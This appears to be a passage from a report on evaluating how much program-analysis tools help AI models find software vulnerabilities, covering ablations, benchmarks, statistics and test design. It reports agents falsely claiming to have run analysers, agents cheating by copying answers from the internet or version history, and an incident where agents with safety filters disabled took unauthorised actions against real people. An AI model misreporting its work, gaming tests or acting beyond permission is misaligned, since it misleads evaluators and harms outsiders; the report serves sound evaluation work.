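The graph helps more when the line making a call doesn't show which code will run. In Go, for example, a program can call a method through an interface, which is a list of methods that many types may implement. An agent without a graph then has to search for those types, which takes longer but is often possible.

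Models can also replace more sophisticated tools. Gemini 3 Flash traced private data through Android apps better than a dedicated taint analyser. In Anthropic's logic-bug experiment, Mythos 5 found most of its bugs in the informed symbolic-execution runs by reading the code.

### The Wake 5 ablation

Gattermayer and Převrátil tested structural lookups on a production proof-of-stake blockchain client written in Go. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, each reviewed 168 cases at the highest reasoning setting, once with the lookups and once without. In 128 cases the question named a potential issue, and the other 40 were open-ended.

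The agents had eleven tools for finding where the code defines or uses a name, which types implement an interface, and which functions a given function calls or is called by. The main results cover the 134 cases where all three models gave a usable verdict both times. Of these, 55 contained a known bug and 79 contained no real bug.

| Model | Known bugs found, with and without tools | 95% interval for the change | Non-bugs rejected, with and without tools | 95% interval for the change | Precision, with and without tools |
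|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 38 and 39 | −9.8 to +6.1 points | 70 and 69 | −4.3 to +6.8 points | 80.9% and 79.6% |
| Terra | 32 and 34 | −13.7 to +6.4 points | 70 and 66 | −1.9 to +12.0 points | 78.0% and 72.3% |
| Luna | 32 and 32 | −8.7 to +8.7 points | 67 and 63 | −0.9 to +11.0 points | 72.7% and 66.7% |

No model found more of the known bugs with the tools, but all three rejected more of the non-bugs, which raised their precision by 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points. None of the paired differences is statistically significant, and each case had only one run per setting, so chance could explain changes of this size. When the researchers repeated four cases, one verdict changed.

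The upper ends of the recall intervals correspond to three to five extra bugs found out of 55, so a large gain from these tools is unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Even if the tools had never caused a model to miss a bug, they would have had to help it find six others for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The models also differed in how often they used the tools.

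| Model | Runs that used the tools | Average calls per run | Change in model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 76.2% | 8.0 | +8.1% |
| Terra | 32.1% | 1.3 | 0.0% |
| Luna | 96.4% | 10.1 | +12.7% |

Terra did not call the tools in most of its runs, so its two settings were nearly identical. If the tools raised recall by 10 points in the runs where Terra used them, the average gain would be about 3 points, or fewer than two of the 55 bugs, which is too small for the experiment to have detected.

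Luna used the tools in almost every run, so failure to use them can't explain why it found exactly as many bugs as it did without them, at a higher cost.

Gattermayer and Převrátil conclude that the tools helped the models verify bugs but not discover them. The evidence for the help with verification is weak. With the tools, Terra and Luna each rejected four more non-bugs, even though Luna called the tools about eight times as often. If the tools caused the improvement, Luna should probably have gained more, unless Terra happened to call them in the few cases where they mattered.

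Two smaller experiments also showed little difference between the two settings. In the first, the three models had to write runnable demonstrations of ten known bugs, and they succeeded 11 times out of 30 in one setting and 12 in the other. In the second, a smaller open-weight model received only a general request for a deep security analysis. It found 6 of 45 known bugs in one setting and 5 in the other.

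### Tools that answer the wrong question

The tools in the Go experiment had no query for taint, reachability or vulnerabilities. A model could use them to learn which functions called a suspicious one, but not whether untrusted data could reach it, or which changes to stored data came before a call to outside code. In the voucher example, a list of the function's callers would be accurate but almost useless, because the flaw is a price that breaks an unwritten rule.

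Gattermayer and Převrátil call for a follow-up with security-specific tools, such as those that report taint paths or suggest invariants, on cases where it is clear how each tool could lead to the answer. Their experiment gives no direct evidence about such tools, and it covers only one codebase and models from one company.

The set-up may also have limited how much the tools could help. At least 94 of the 134 cases named a potential issue, so the model had less searching to do. In both settings, a second copy of Luna answered research questions about the code, so the models could look things up even without the tools.

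An agent can also use a good tool to check the wrong thing. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had OpenAI's coding agent implement the Zstd compression format in Rust, using GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort. The prompts differed only in a short addition, such as an instruction to use fuzzing, property-based testing, SMT solvers or the proof checker Lean. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each level and measured the share of runs whose code passed every hidden test.

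No technique did much better than the rest, and agents with no additional instruction did well above average. Luu found that many agents had written their usual tests inside the framework that the prompt named. Others had used the technique superficially. With formal methods, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. With property-based testing, they relied heavily on random inputs that the program rejected, or they checked something trivial.

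In one of Luu's examples of a poor test, the agent tests a feature that handles four data streams by giving it four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the code mixed them up.

Luu tested whether agents could write correct code, which is different from finding flaws in someone else's. But both tasks require choosing a property that might fail and generating inputs that stress it, so an agent that does this badly when writing code may also do it badly when looking for vulnerabilities.

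The short prompts were meant to represent a user with no expertise in testing. Luu also tried longer instructions. Three ready-made sets underperformed, but one that Luu wrote to steer agents away from their usual habits did reasonably well. This weakens the argument that an attacker would get the same null result as an evaluator, because an attacker who knows how agents misuse a technique may be able to correct them.

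### Whether agents can set up the tools

In the government exercise, agents worked around missing command-line tools, and in the maze experiment, an agent wrote its own program that used a solver. In both cases, much of the software they needed was already available. Setting up a mature analyser for an unfamiliar project is harder, because the analyser may need particular compilers and libraries, and the project may need a special build.

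Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, measured how well agents set up and run program-analysis tools. Their benchmark, AnalysisBench, pairs seven tools with ten open-source command-line programs to make 35 tasks. The tools include the fuzzer AFL++, the symbolic execution engine KLEE and several static analysers. For each task, an agent has to build a working environment from scratch and run the tool on the program, within five hours and $2 of model fees.

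An attempt counted as a success only if the tool produced real output about the project. Installing the tool or running it on a toy file wasn't enough. The researchers compared four agents, each with four inexpensive models, and checked the results by hand.

| Agent | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent, which writes whole scripts in advance | 9% | 6% | 3% | 23% |
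| Mini-SWE-Agent, a general coding agent | 9% | 20% | 57% | 63% |
| ExecutionAgent, built to get projects running | 40% | 54% | 57% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent, built for this task | 54% | 75% | 91% | 94% |

With the best of these models, a general coding agent set up the tool correctly in almost two-thirds of the tasks. None of the four models tested was a frontier model, so today's strongest models would presumably do better. One successful AnalysisAgent run took 12 minutes and cost $0.39 to get KLEE working on a port scanner.

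This supports the view that a strong model with a command line and internet access can supply many of its own tools. It gives less reason to trust tests in sealed sandboxes, where an agent can't download anything. The benchmark also leaves out libraries, because analysing one usually requires a fuzz driver or similar program. Many of the targets in the previous sections were libraries.

An agent may also report that it has used a tool when it hasn't. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Mini-SWE-Agent reported success on every task, but the researchers could confirm only 57% of those successes. Some agents installed an analyser, displayed its help message and stopped. An evaluator who relied on the agent's report could conclude that the analyser hadn't helped, when it had never been run on the project.

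Incorrect use of the analysis tool was the most common problem among the failures that Bouzenia and colleagues could trace. Long logs also hurt performance. When the researchers gave AnalysisAgent each command's raw output instead of a condensed version, its success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 89% to 51% in a single run of the benchmark. A harness may therefore help mainly by making a tool's output easier to read, even when the agent could have installed the tool itself.

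Even a tool that an agent has set up well can still find little if it runs too briefly. The agents had instructions to spend no more than three minutes on the final analysis, and in that time AFL++ typically reached less than half a percent of the code. When the researchers ran some of the same set-ups for three hours, AFL++ and KLEE each found one previously unknown defect.

### Tests with no room for improvement

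A tool can also look useless because the test is too easy, which is called a ceiling effect. If a model already succeeds every time without the tool, adding it can't raise the score, even if it might help on a harder target.

A model reached the maximum score on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

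| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some of the test conditions helped the models and others hindered them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access, and AISI notes that their cyber safeguards were off.

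Thesis9's account doesn't mention which program-analysis tools, if any, the models started with, so the result doesn't prove that they needed none. According to Constantin, the Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the runs, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. That is the clearest sign so far that a very strong model can make up for missing tools, although a range tests much more than finding flaws in code.

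In another 12 runs with more tools, GPT-6.2 Astra could succeed at most 12 times, whatever tools the models already had. By the 5% standard from the first section, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Extra tools could therefore raise the true rate by 20 points without changing the score.

The range could still reveal some effects. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but the median cost fell by 61% from one to the other, so the cost might show whether a tool saved effort. Removing tools could also lower the score. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI thinks it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A tool that helped it only part of the way would leave its success rate at zero.

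A ceiling can also distort comparisons between models. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos completed a test of breaking into a live network, and that a cheap harness then closed the gap. It was an attack harness, not a set of program-analysis tools. The result is good evidence that the harness helped weaker models. But Mythos had little left to gain on a test it had already completed, so the result doesn't show that it would gain less on a harder network.

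AISI's ranges have stayed informative only briefly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, so an added tool could have raised or lowered its score. A newer version of the same model then completed both ranges that AISI was using at the time.

GPT-6 Astra scores well below 100% on some other tests, so these could show a benefit from added tools if the tools suit the task. Its success rate on Irregular's real-world suite was 30% on medium challenges and 39% on hard ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the software company noze, reports scores of 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on the version of ExploitBench with recent flaws, compared with 100% on the original ExploitBench.

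### Whether tool effects shrink as models improve

If models increasingly do the tools' work themselves, adding tools should help less with each new generation. Testing this requires running an older and a newer model, each with and without the same tools.

Two of the experiments described earlier were close to this, and they had opposite results. In Google's Naptime experiment, the tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the Antaeus experiment, the shortlist of functions helped Claude Opus 4.7 much more than its successor, Opus 4.8.

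Both results could be right. A model may need a certain level of ability to operate the tools, while more capable models may not need them. The uplift would then rise and later fall as models improve. But two pairs of models on different tests can't establish that pattern. The Antaeus result is also uncertain because there are doubts about its baseline, and its shortlist didn't come from a classical analyser.

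Anthropic's logic-bug scores don't settle the question either, because the comparison across models covers code review alone.

Comparing large and small models from the same period is not a good substitute, because a small new model may differ from a large old one in many ways. It can still test the assumption that more capable models depend less on their set-up. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffolding, then ran five models on general assistant tasks with three kinds of scaffolding.

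Contrary to the prediction, the gap between the best and worst scaffolding on the harder tasks was larger for Claude Opus 4.7 (28 percentage points) than for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22 points), after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect. Starace had turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made scaffolds with a planning step more valuable than usual. One of the three scaffolds also had a different set of tools.

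Uplift can decline as models improve even if the tool remains just as good at catching what they miss. A tool that catches half of the flaws a model misses would raise a weak model's score from 20% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%, so the gain would fall from 40 points to 5. A developer worried about the last few flaws in a well-defended system might value those 5 points more than the 40.

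The evidence does not cover the current generation of models. Naptime's models date from 2024, and Opus 4.8 is well behind today's best. The Go ablation is more recent, but its highest-scoring model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The ablation's results may not carry over to the Astra models, which might need the tools even less or make much better use of them.

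## How to measure the effect of tools in an evaluation

Each experiment described so far lacks at least one of the results needed to measure what analysis tools add to a model. DARPA's contest, for example, did not test the models without the tools. An evaluation designed to measure this would collect all the needed results on the same flaws.

### Four arms

Researchers call each version of a set-up an arm. This comparison needs four:

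- the analysis tools without a model, run by someone who knows them
- the model with a general command line
- the model with the analysis tools added
- the pooled finds of the first two arms, with duplicates removed

The fourth arm needs no extra runs because evaluators can calculate it from the results of the first two. If T, M, C and P are the numbers of flaws found in the four arms, in that order, then P = T + M − (flaws found by both the tools and the model). Subtracting each baseline (T, M or P) from C gives a different kind of uplift.

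| Baseline | Uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a command line | C − M | How far a test without the tools understates what the pair can do |
| Tools alone | C − T | What the model adds for an attacker who already has the tools |
| Pooled finds | C − P | What connecting the two adds to running them separately |

In the earlier example of 100 vulnerable programs, the tools find 15 flaws, the model finds 20 and the combination finds 25, so the uplift is 5 over the model and 10 over the tools. If the tools and the model have 10 finds in common, pooling their separate results also gives 25, so connecting them adds nothing. An evaluator could then truthfully report either 67% more flaws than the tools alone or no gain over the pooled total, depending on the baseline. If they have only 5 finds in common, the pooled total is 30, and the connected system does worse than two separate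 searches.

C − M matters most for a capability evaluation because the usual test measures M. C − P matters for planning because, if it is close to zero, an institute can test the model and the tools separately and add up the results, without building anything to connect them.

### Two searches usually find more than one

The pooled arm has an advantage unrelated to tools because it combines two searches. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a study by the security company Echo that shows how large this advantage can be. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects with the same harness. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by just one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Each model found about 48 issues on average,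 so the pooled total was about 2.5 times what an average model found alone.

Echo concludes that different models lead people to different weaknesses. That may be right, but chance alone could produce almost the same figures. Suppose three runs of a single model each independently had a one in six chance of finding any given flaw. For every 100 flaws that only one run found, there would be, on average, 20 that two runs found and 1.3 that all three found. To show that the models differ, Echo would have to compare them with repeated runs of the same model.

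The same check is useful when one of the searches is a fuzzer. Evaluators can pool the results of two runs of the model alone, then see whether adding a fuzzer to the first run finds more than adding the second run did.

### The Go ablation as a worked example

The Go ablation in the previous section tested models with and without tools for looking up the structure of the code, so it measured C and M directly. These tools don't report flaws by themselves, so T is zero and P equals M. GPT-5.6 Sol found 38 of the 55 known bugs with the tools and 39 without them. The uplift from pairing them is therefore −1 over the model alone and +38 over the tools alone. The +38 is correct, but it doesn't show whether the tools helped.

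The next question is how far chance could have moved the −1. Each model reviewed the same bugs in both arms, so only the bugs whose result changed carry information about the tools. If a model found *a* bugs only with the tools and *b* bugs only without them, out of *n*, the change in recall is d = (a − b)/n. Gattermayer and Převrátil calculated the 95% interval as

d ± 1.96 × √( [(a + b)/n − d²] / n )

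Working backwards from their published intervals gives the number of bugs that changed for each model.

| Model | Found in both arms | Only with tools | Only without tools | 95% margin either side | Bugs needed to detect a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 36 | 2 | 3 | 8.0 points | About 290 |
| Terra | 29 | 3 | 5 | 10.0 points | About 460 |
| Luna | 29 | 3 | 3 | 8.7 points | About 340 |

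With margins this wide, the experiment can't exclude a gain of several points. The formula is only approximate when so few results change, but with only 55 bugs, a more exact method wouldn't tell us much more.

The last column estimates n, the number of bugs needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gain is real. It uses a standard approximation, n ≈ 7.85 × q / g², where q is the share of bugs whose result changes and g is the gain to detect. For Sol, q is 5/55 and g is 0.05, which gives about 290 bugs. Detecting a 2-point gain would take roughly 1,800 to 2,900 bugs. These estimates assume that results would change about as often in a larger experiment.

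Using the same bugs in both arms reduces the number needed to detect a gain. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question, because this removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. If each arm had its own set of bugs and recall was around 60%, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,500 bugs per arm.

Many cyber benchmarks are far smaller than this. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes an experiment on it in which a more capable terminal and web search seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. Claude's success rate rose from 17.5% to 20%, a gain of one task, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to between 10% and 15%, a loss of one to three tasks.

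An evaluation needs far fewer cases to detect a very large effect. Yan also describes Incalmo, a system that lets a model plan a network attack in broad steps and passes the details to specialised agents. Claude Sonnet 4 captured important data in 37 of 40 simulated networks with Incalmo, compared with 3 of 40 with the previous best system.

A result near zero does not by itself show that a tool makes no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in model behaviour, sets in advance a range of differences too small to matter and requires the whole uncertainty interval to fall within it. If Gattermayer and Převrátil had set the limit at 5 points, none of their three models would have met it.

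### What repeated runs add

A model can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance rather than the tools. Running every case several times in each arm and averaging the results reduces this noise.

Repeated runs are not a substitute for testing on more bugs. Five runs on each of 55 bugs produce 275 results, but a tool that suits those 55 bugs may not suit others. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, warns that the usual error estimates can be less than a third of the correct size when they treat repeated answers as independent. An error estimate that is a third of the correct size implies nine times as much data as the evaluators have.

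Starace resampled whole tasks, so that all three attempts at a task stayed together. Bugs from the same project may also need to be resampled together, because a tool that can't process a project will fail on every bug in it.

Evaluators can also repeat the command-line arm and compare the two sets of runs. Any difference must be due to chance, so this shows how large an apparent effect can be when nothing has changed.

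### Equal budgets, at more than one level

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra budget than older ones.

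AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points. On the same curve, a tool that halved the tokens needed for every task would also add about 5.4 points, even if it didn't help the model solve any task that it couldn't solve with a larger budget.

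It takes tests at several budgets to tell whether a tool only saves effort or lets the model find flaws it otherwise couldn't. If the tool only saves effort, the model can reach the same scores without it, given a larger budget. If it lets the model find new flaws, the model still scores higher with the tool at the largest budget. The same applies to time limits. According to Yan, Claude Mythos built 157 working exploits on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 204 with six hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes.

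Unequal budgets can make one method look far better than it is. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents that could talk to each other found 266 with 27 million tokens. But the separate agents had to look in the core code, and about half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. The two methods had only 12 finds in common.

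Tokens are also an incomplete measure, because a fuzzer uses processor time and no tokens, while money covers both. Suppose evaluators spend $50 on the tools alone and $50 on the model alone. The pooled arm then costs $100, so the combined arm should get $100 too. The evaluators would also need to run the model alone with $100, because otherwise C − M would include the benefit of the extra money.

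### Expected cost per success

A low success rate can make a real ability look negligible. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. Its two examples come from a leading model's results on the company's own challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
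|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% can still matter, because many attackers could afford $224. Failed runs account for most of the cost because they use the whole budget, while successful runs stop early.

The estimate is very uncertain when successes are rare. For example, a single success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% in the second row. The 95% interval for the true success rate would then be about 0.1% to 21%, which corresponds to a cost per success of between about $190 and $38,000.

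The Go ablation also looks different by this measure. With the tools, each known bug cost 12.7% more for Luna, about 11% more for Sol and about 6% more for Terra. Chance may explain much of the increase, but these results give no evidence that the tools saved money.

AISI and Irregular expect the cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget per run grows. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. They suggest setting the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest. This is reasonable for estimating what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but a well-funded attacker might keep going, and some of the hardest tasks are solved only in long runs.

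Irregular applies cost per success only to attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. A spy agency attacking one closely watched system may get only one attempt, so the success rate on the first few tries matters more. When a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. In that case, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they stopped, because failing after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failing after $2.

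### Reading the logs

Two arms designed to differ can be nearly identical in practice, as Terra's were in the Go ablation. A log, the full record of what an agent did, can show that the agent never called a tool, or that the tool crashed, returned nothing or produced more text than the agent could use.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from many evaluations. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. The paper also describes refusals that the scoring software counted as failures, and runs that hit a time limit shortly before they would have succeeded.

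Cheating also inflates scores. Some agents looked up the answers online, and others found the corrected code in a project's version history. In a test of analysis tools, this could hide a real effect, because an agent that can copy the answer can succeed with or without the tool.

Evaluators can't read thousands of long logs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several AI models review each log and rate their confidence that the agent cheated. These models make mistakes, so people need to check a sample of their ratings. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller procedure.

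If the logs show that a tool was broken, evaluators should fix it and rerun the affected cases, since a competent attacker would do the same. If the tool worked and the model ignored it, they should keep those runs in the main result. A model may call a tool mainly on hard cases, so comparing only the runs that used it with all the runs that didn't could make a helpful tool look harmful.

### Choosing the flaws

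Evaluators usually adjust prompts and settings before the final test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they do this on different tasks from those they report. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final result. It doesn't formally cover agents, but says many of its practices apply to them.

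With 55 bugs, that split would leave only 11 to 17 for the final comparison. The network adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so a large benchmark could set aside a smaller share for adjustment. Both arms should also get the same amount of adjustment. If engineers spend a month improving the arm with tools and an afternoon on the arm without them, the result will reflect the extra engineering as well as the effect of the tools.

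Testing on flaws that a model did not see in training matters because a model that remembers where a flaw is has little need to search for it, which tends to make tools look less useful. Yan describes a test of AI attacks on smart contracts that separated out the contracts attackers first exploited after the models' training data ended. The full set had 405 contracts, but only 20 met this condition for Claude Opus 4.5, which exploited 13 of them.

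The need for fresh flaws conflicts with the need for hundreds of them. One compromise is to measure the tools' effect on a large, older set and check whether a small, fresh set shows an effect in the same direction. Keeping the tasks private also helps them stay fresh longer.

The source of the flaws can favour one arm. According to Yan, CyberGym takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, so it covers memory errors that a sanitizer can detect. Fuzzers found those flaws, so the tools-alone arm would probably do well given enough time. A benchmark like this also can't measure whether a model finds flaws that fuzzers miss.

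Results from a benchmark with only one class of flaw may not apply to other classes. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measures how well AI systems find one kind of access-control flaw, in which a user can reach someone else's data by changing an identifier. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, but this effect may not carry over to memory errors. Semgrep also sells one of the harnesses it tested. It scored Claude Mythos using a different method from the one it used for other models, and says the choice of method changed its results enough to justify rerunning them.

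An average over several classes of flaws can hide a large effect on one of them. If a tool adds 20 points on one class out of five and nothing on the others, the average rises by only 4 points. Detecting a 4-point effect takes hundreds of flaws, but detecting a 20-point effect within one class could take as few as 40. Evaluators who have reason to expect an effect on a particular class should therefore say so in advance and test that class separately.

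### How much effort is enough

No test can include every tool an attacker might use, and a single score can't represent every kind of attacker, so evaluators have to decide which attacker they are trying to match. Someone with little experience might install a free harness and run it unchanged. A criminal group could spend a few weeks adapting one, and a state could employ a team of specialists for years.

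Evaluators can report results at increasing levels of effort, such as with a plain command line, a freely available harness, and a harness adapted by experts. If the last step adds little to the score, that is some evidence that further work wouldn't add much either. If it adds 15 points, the evaluators have probably not reached the limit of what the model can do, and any decision based on the score needs a wider safety margin.

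Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the scaffolding for two of the models in its best-known study, and less on the others. That seems enough to represent what a small, competent group would do, but a state could easily spend a hundred times as many engineer-weeks.

The expected cost per success can include the cost of the attacker's preparation. For example, if a harness costs $50,000 to build and lowers the cost of each success from $965 to $500, it pays for itself after 108 successes. It would be worth building for a group that attacks thousands of targets, but not for one that needs a single success. Irregular points out that when a test already uses a strong harness, an attacker who can't reproduce it will face higher costs than the test measured.

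### Who should run the tests, and what they cost

Developers have the best access because they can test a model before release, switch off its safeguards and keep complete logs, but they also have an interest in the result. Government institutes are more independent, although AISI depends on voluntary agreements with the companies for its access to advanced models, according to Shepparton News. Companies that sell analysis tools know them best but have a reason to find that they help. The Go ablation is more convincing because ack3 offers similar lookups in its own product and still reported no gain in recall.

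A sensible division of labour would have the developer provide access to the model, an institute choose the flaws and keep them private, and specialists set up the tools. Before the first run, the institute could publish its plan, including the main measure and the smallest gain that would matter. That would stop anyone from choosing the most convenient baseline afterwards.

The model fees are manageable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, testing 300 flaws three times in each of two arms that use a model would take 1,800 runs and cost about $18,000. Irregular's average costs were under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few. Fees for today's models may differ, and each additional budget level or model adds to the total.

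Preparing the flaws could cost more than running the models. Yan reports that each of the 40 web application flaws in CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours to reproduce and package. At that rate, 300 flaws would take 1,500 to 7,200 hours, or roughly one to four years of work for one person. An institute could reuse the flaws to test several models, but each new model would be more likely to have seen them in training.

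### The hazards of a strong test

Testing a capable model with good tools and fewer safeguards can itself cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

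According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards and the internet access. AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what not to do online. It ended the tests after detecting the activity.

Cutting off internet access would remove much of this danger, but it would also stop an agent from downloading a tool that an attacker could easily get. Evaluators can avoid that trade-off by installing the relevant tools before they cut off access. They would still have to guess which tools the agent might want, but they could check the logs to see what it had tried to download.

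A harness built for testing could also reach attackers, who would then not have to build their own. Building one may be the main obstacle for less skilled groups. Publishing the harness would let other researchers check the results and help defenders find flaws in their own software, but it could not be undone. Evaluators can reduce the risk by storing the harness as securely as the model's own files, and by stopping once a flaw is confirmed when the question is only whether the tools help find one. They can also publish the types of tools, the budgets and the results for each arm without releasing the software that connects the tools.

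The risk depends on how much better the harness is than what anyone can already download. A test built from the DARPA finalists' published code would give attackers little they don't already have. Its result would apply directly to attackers who use public tools, but could understate what a group with a better private harness could do.
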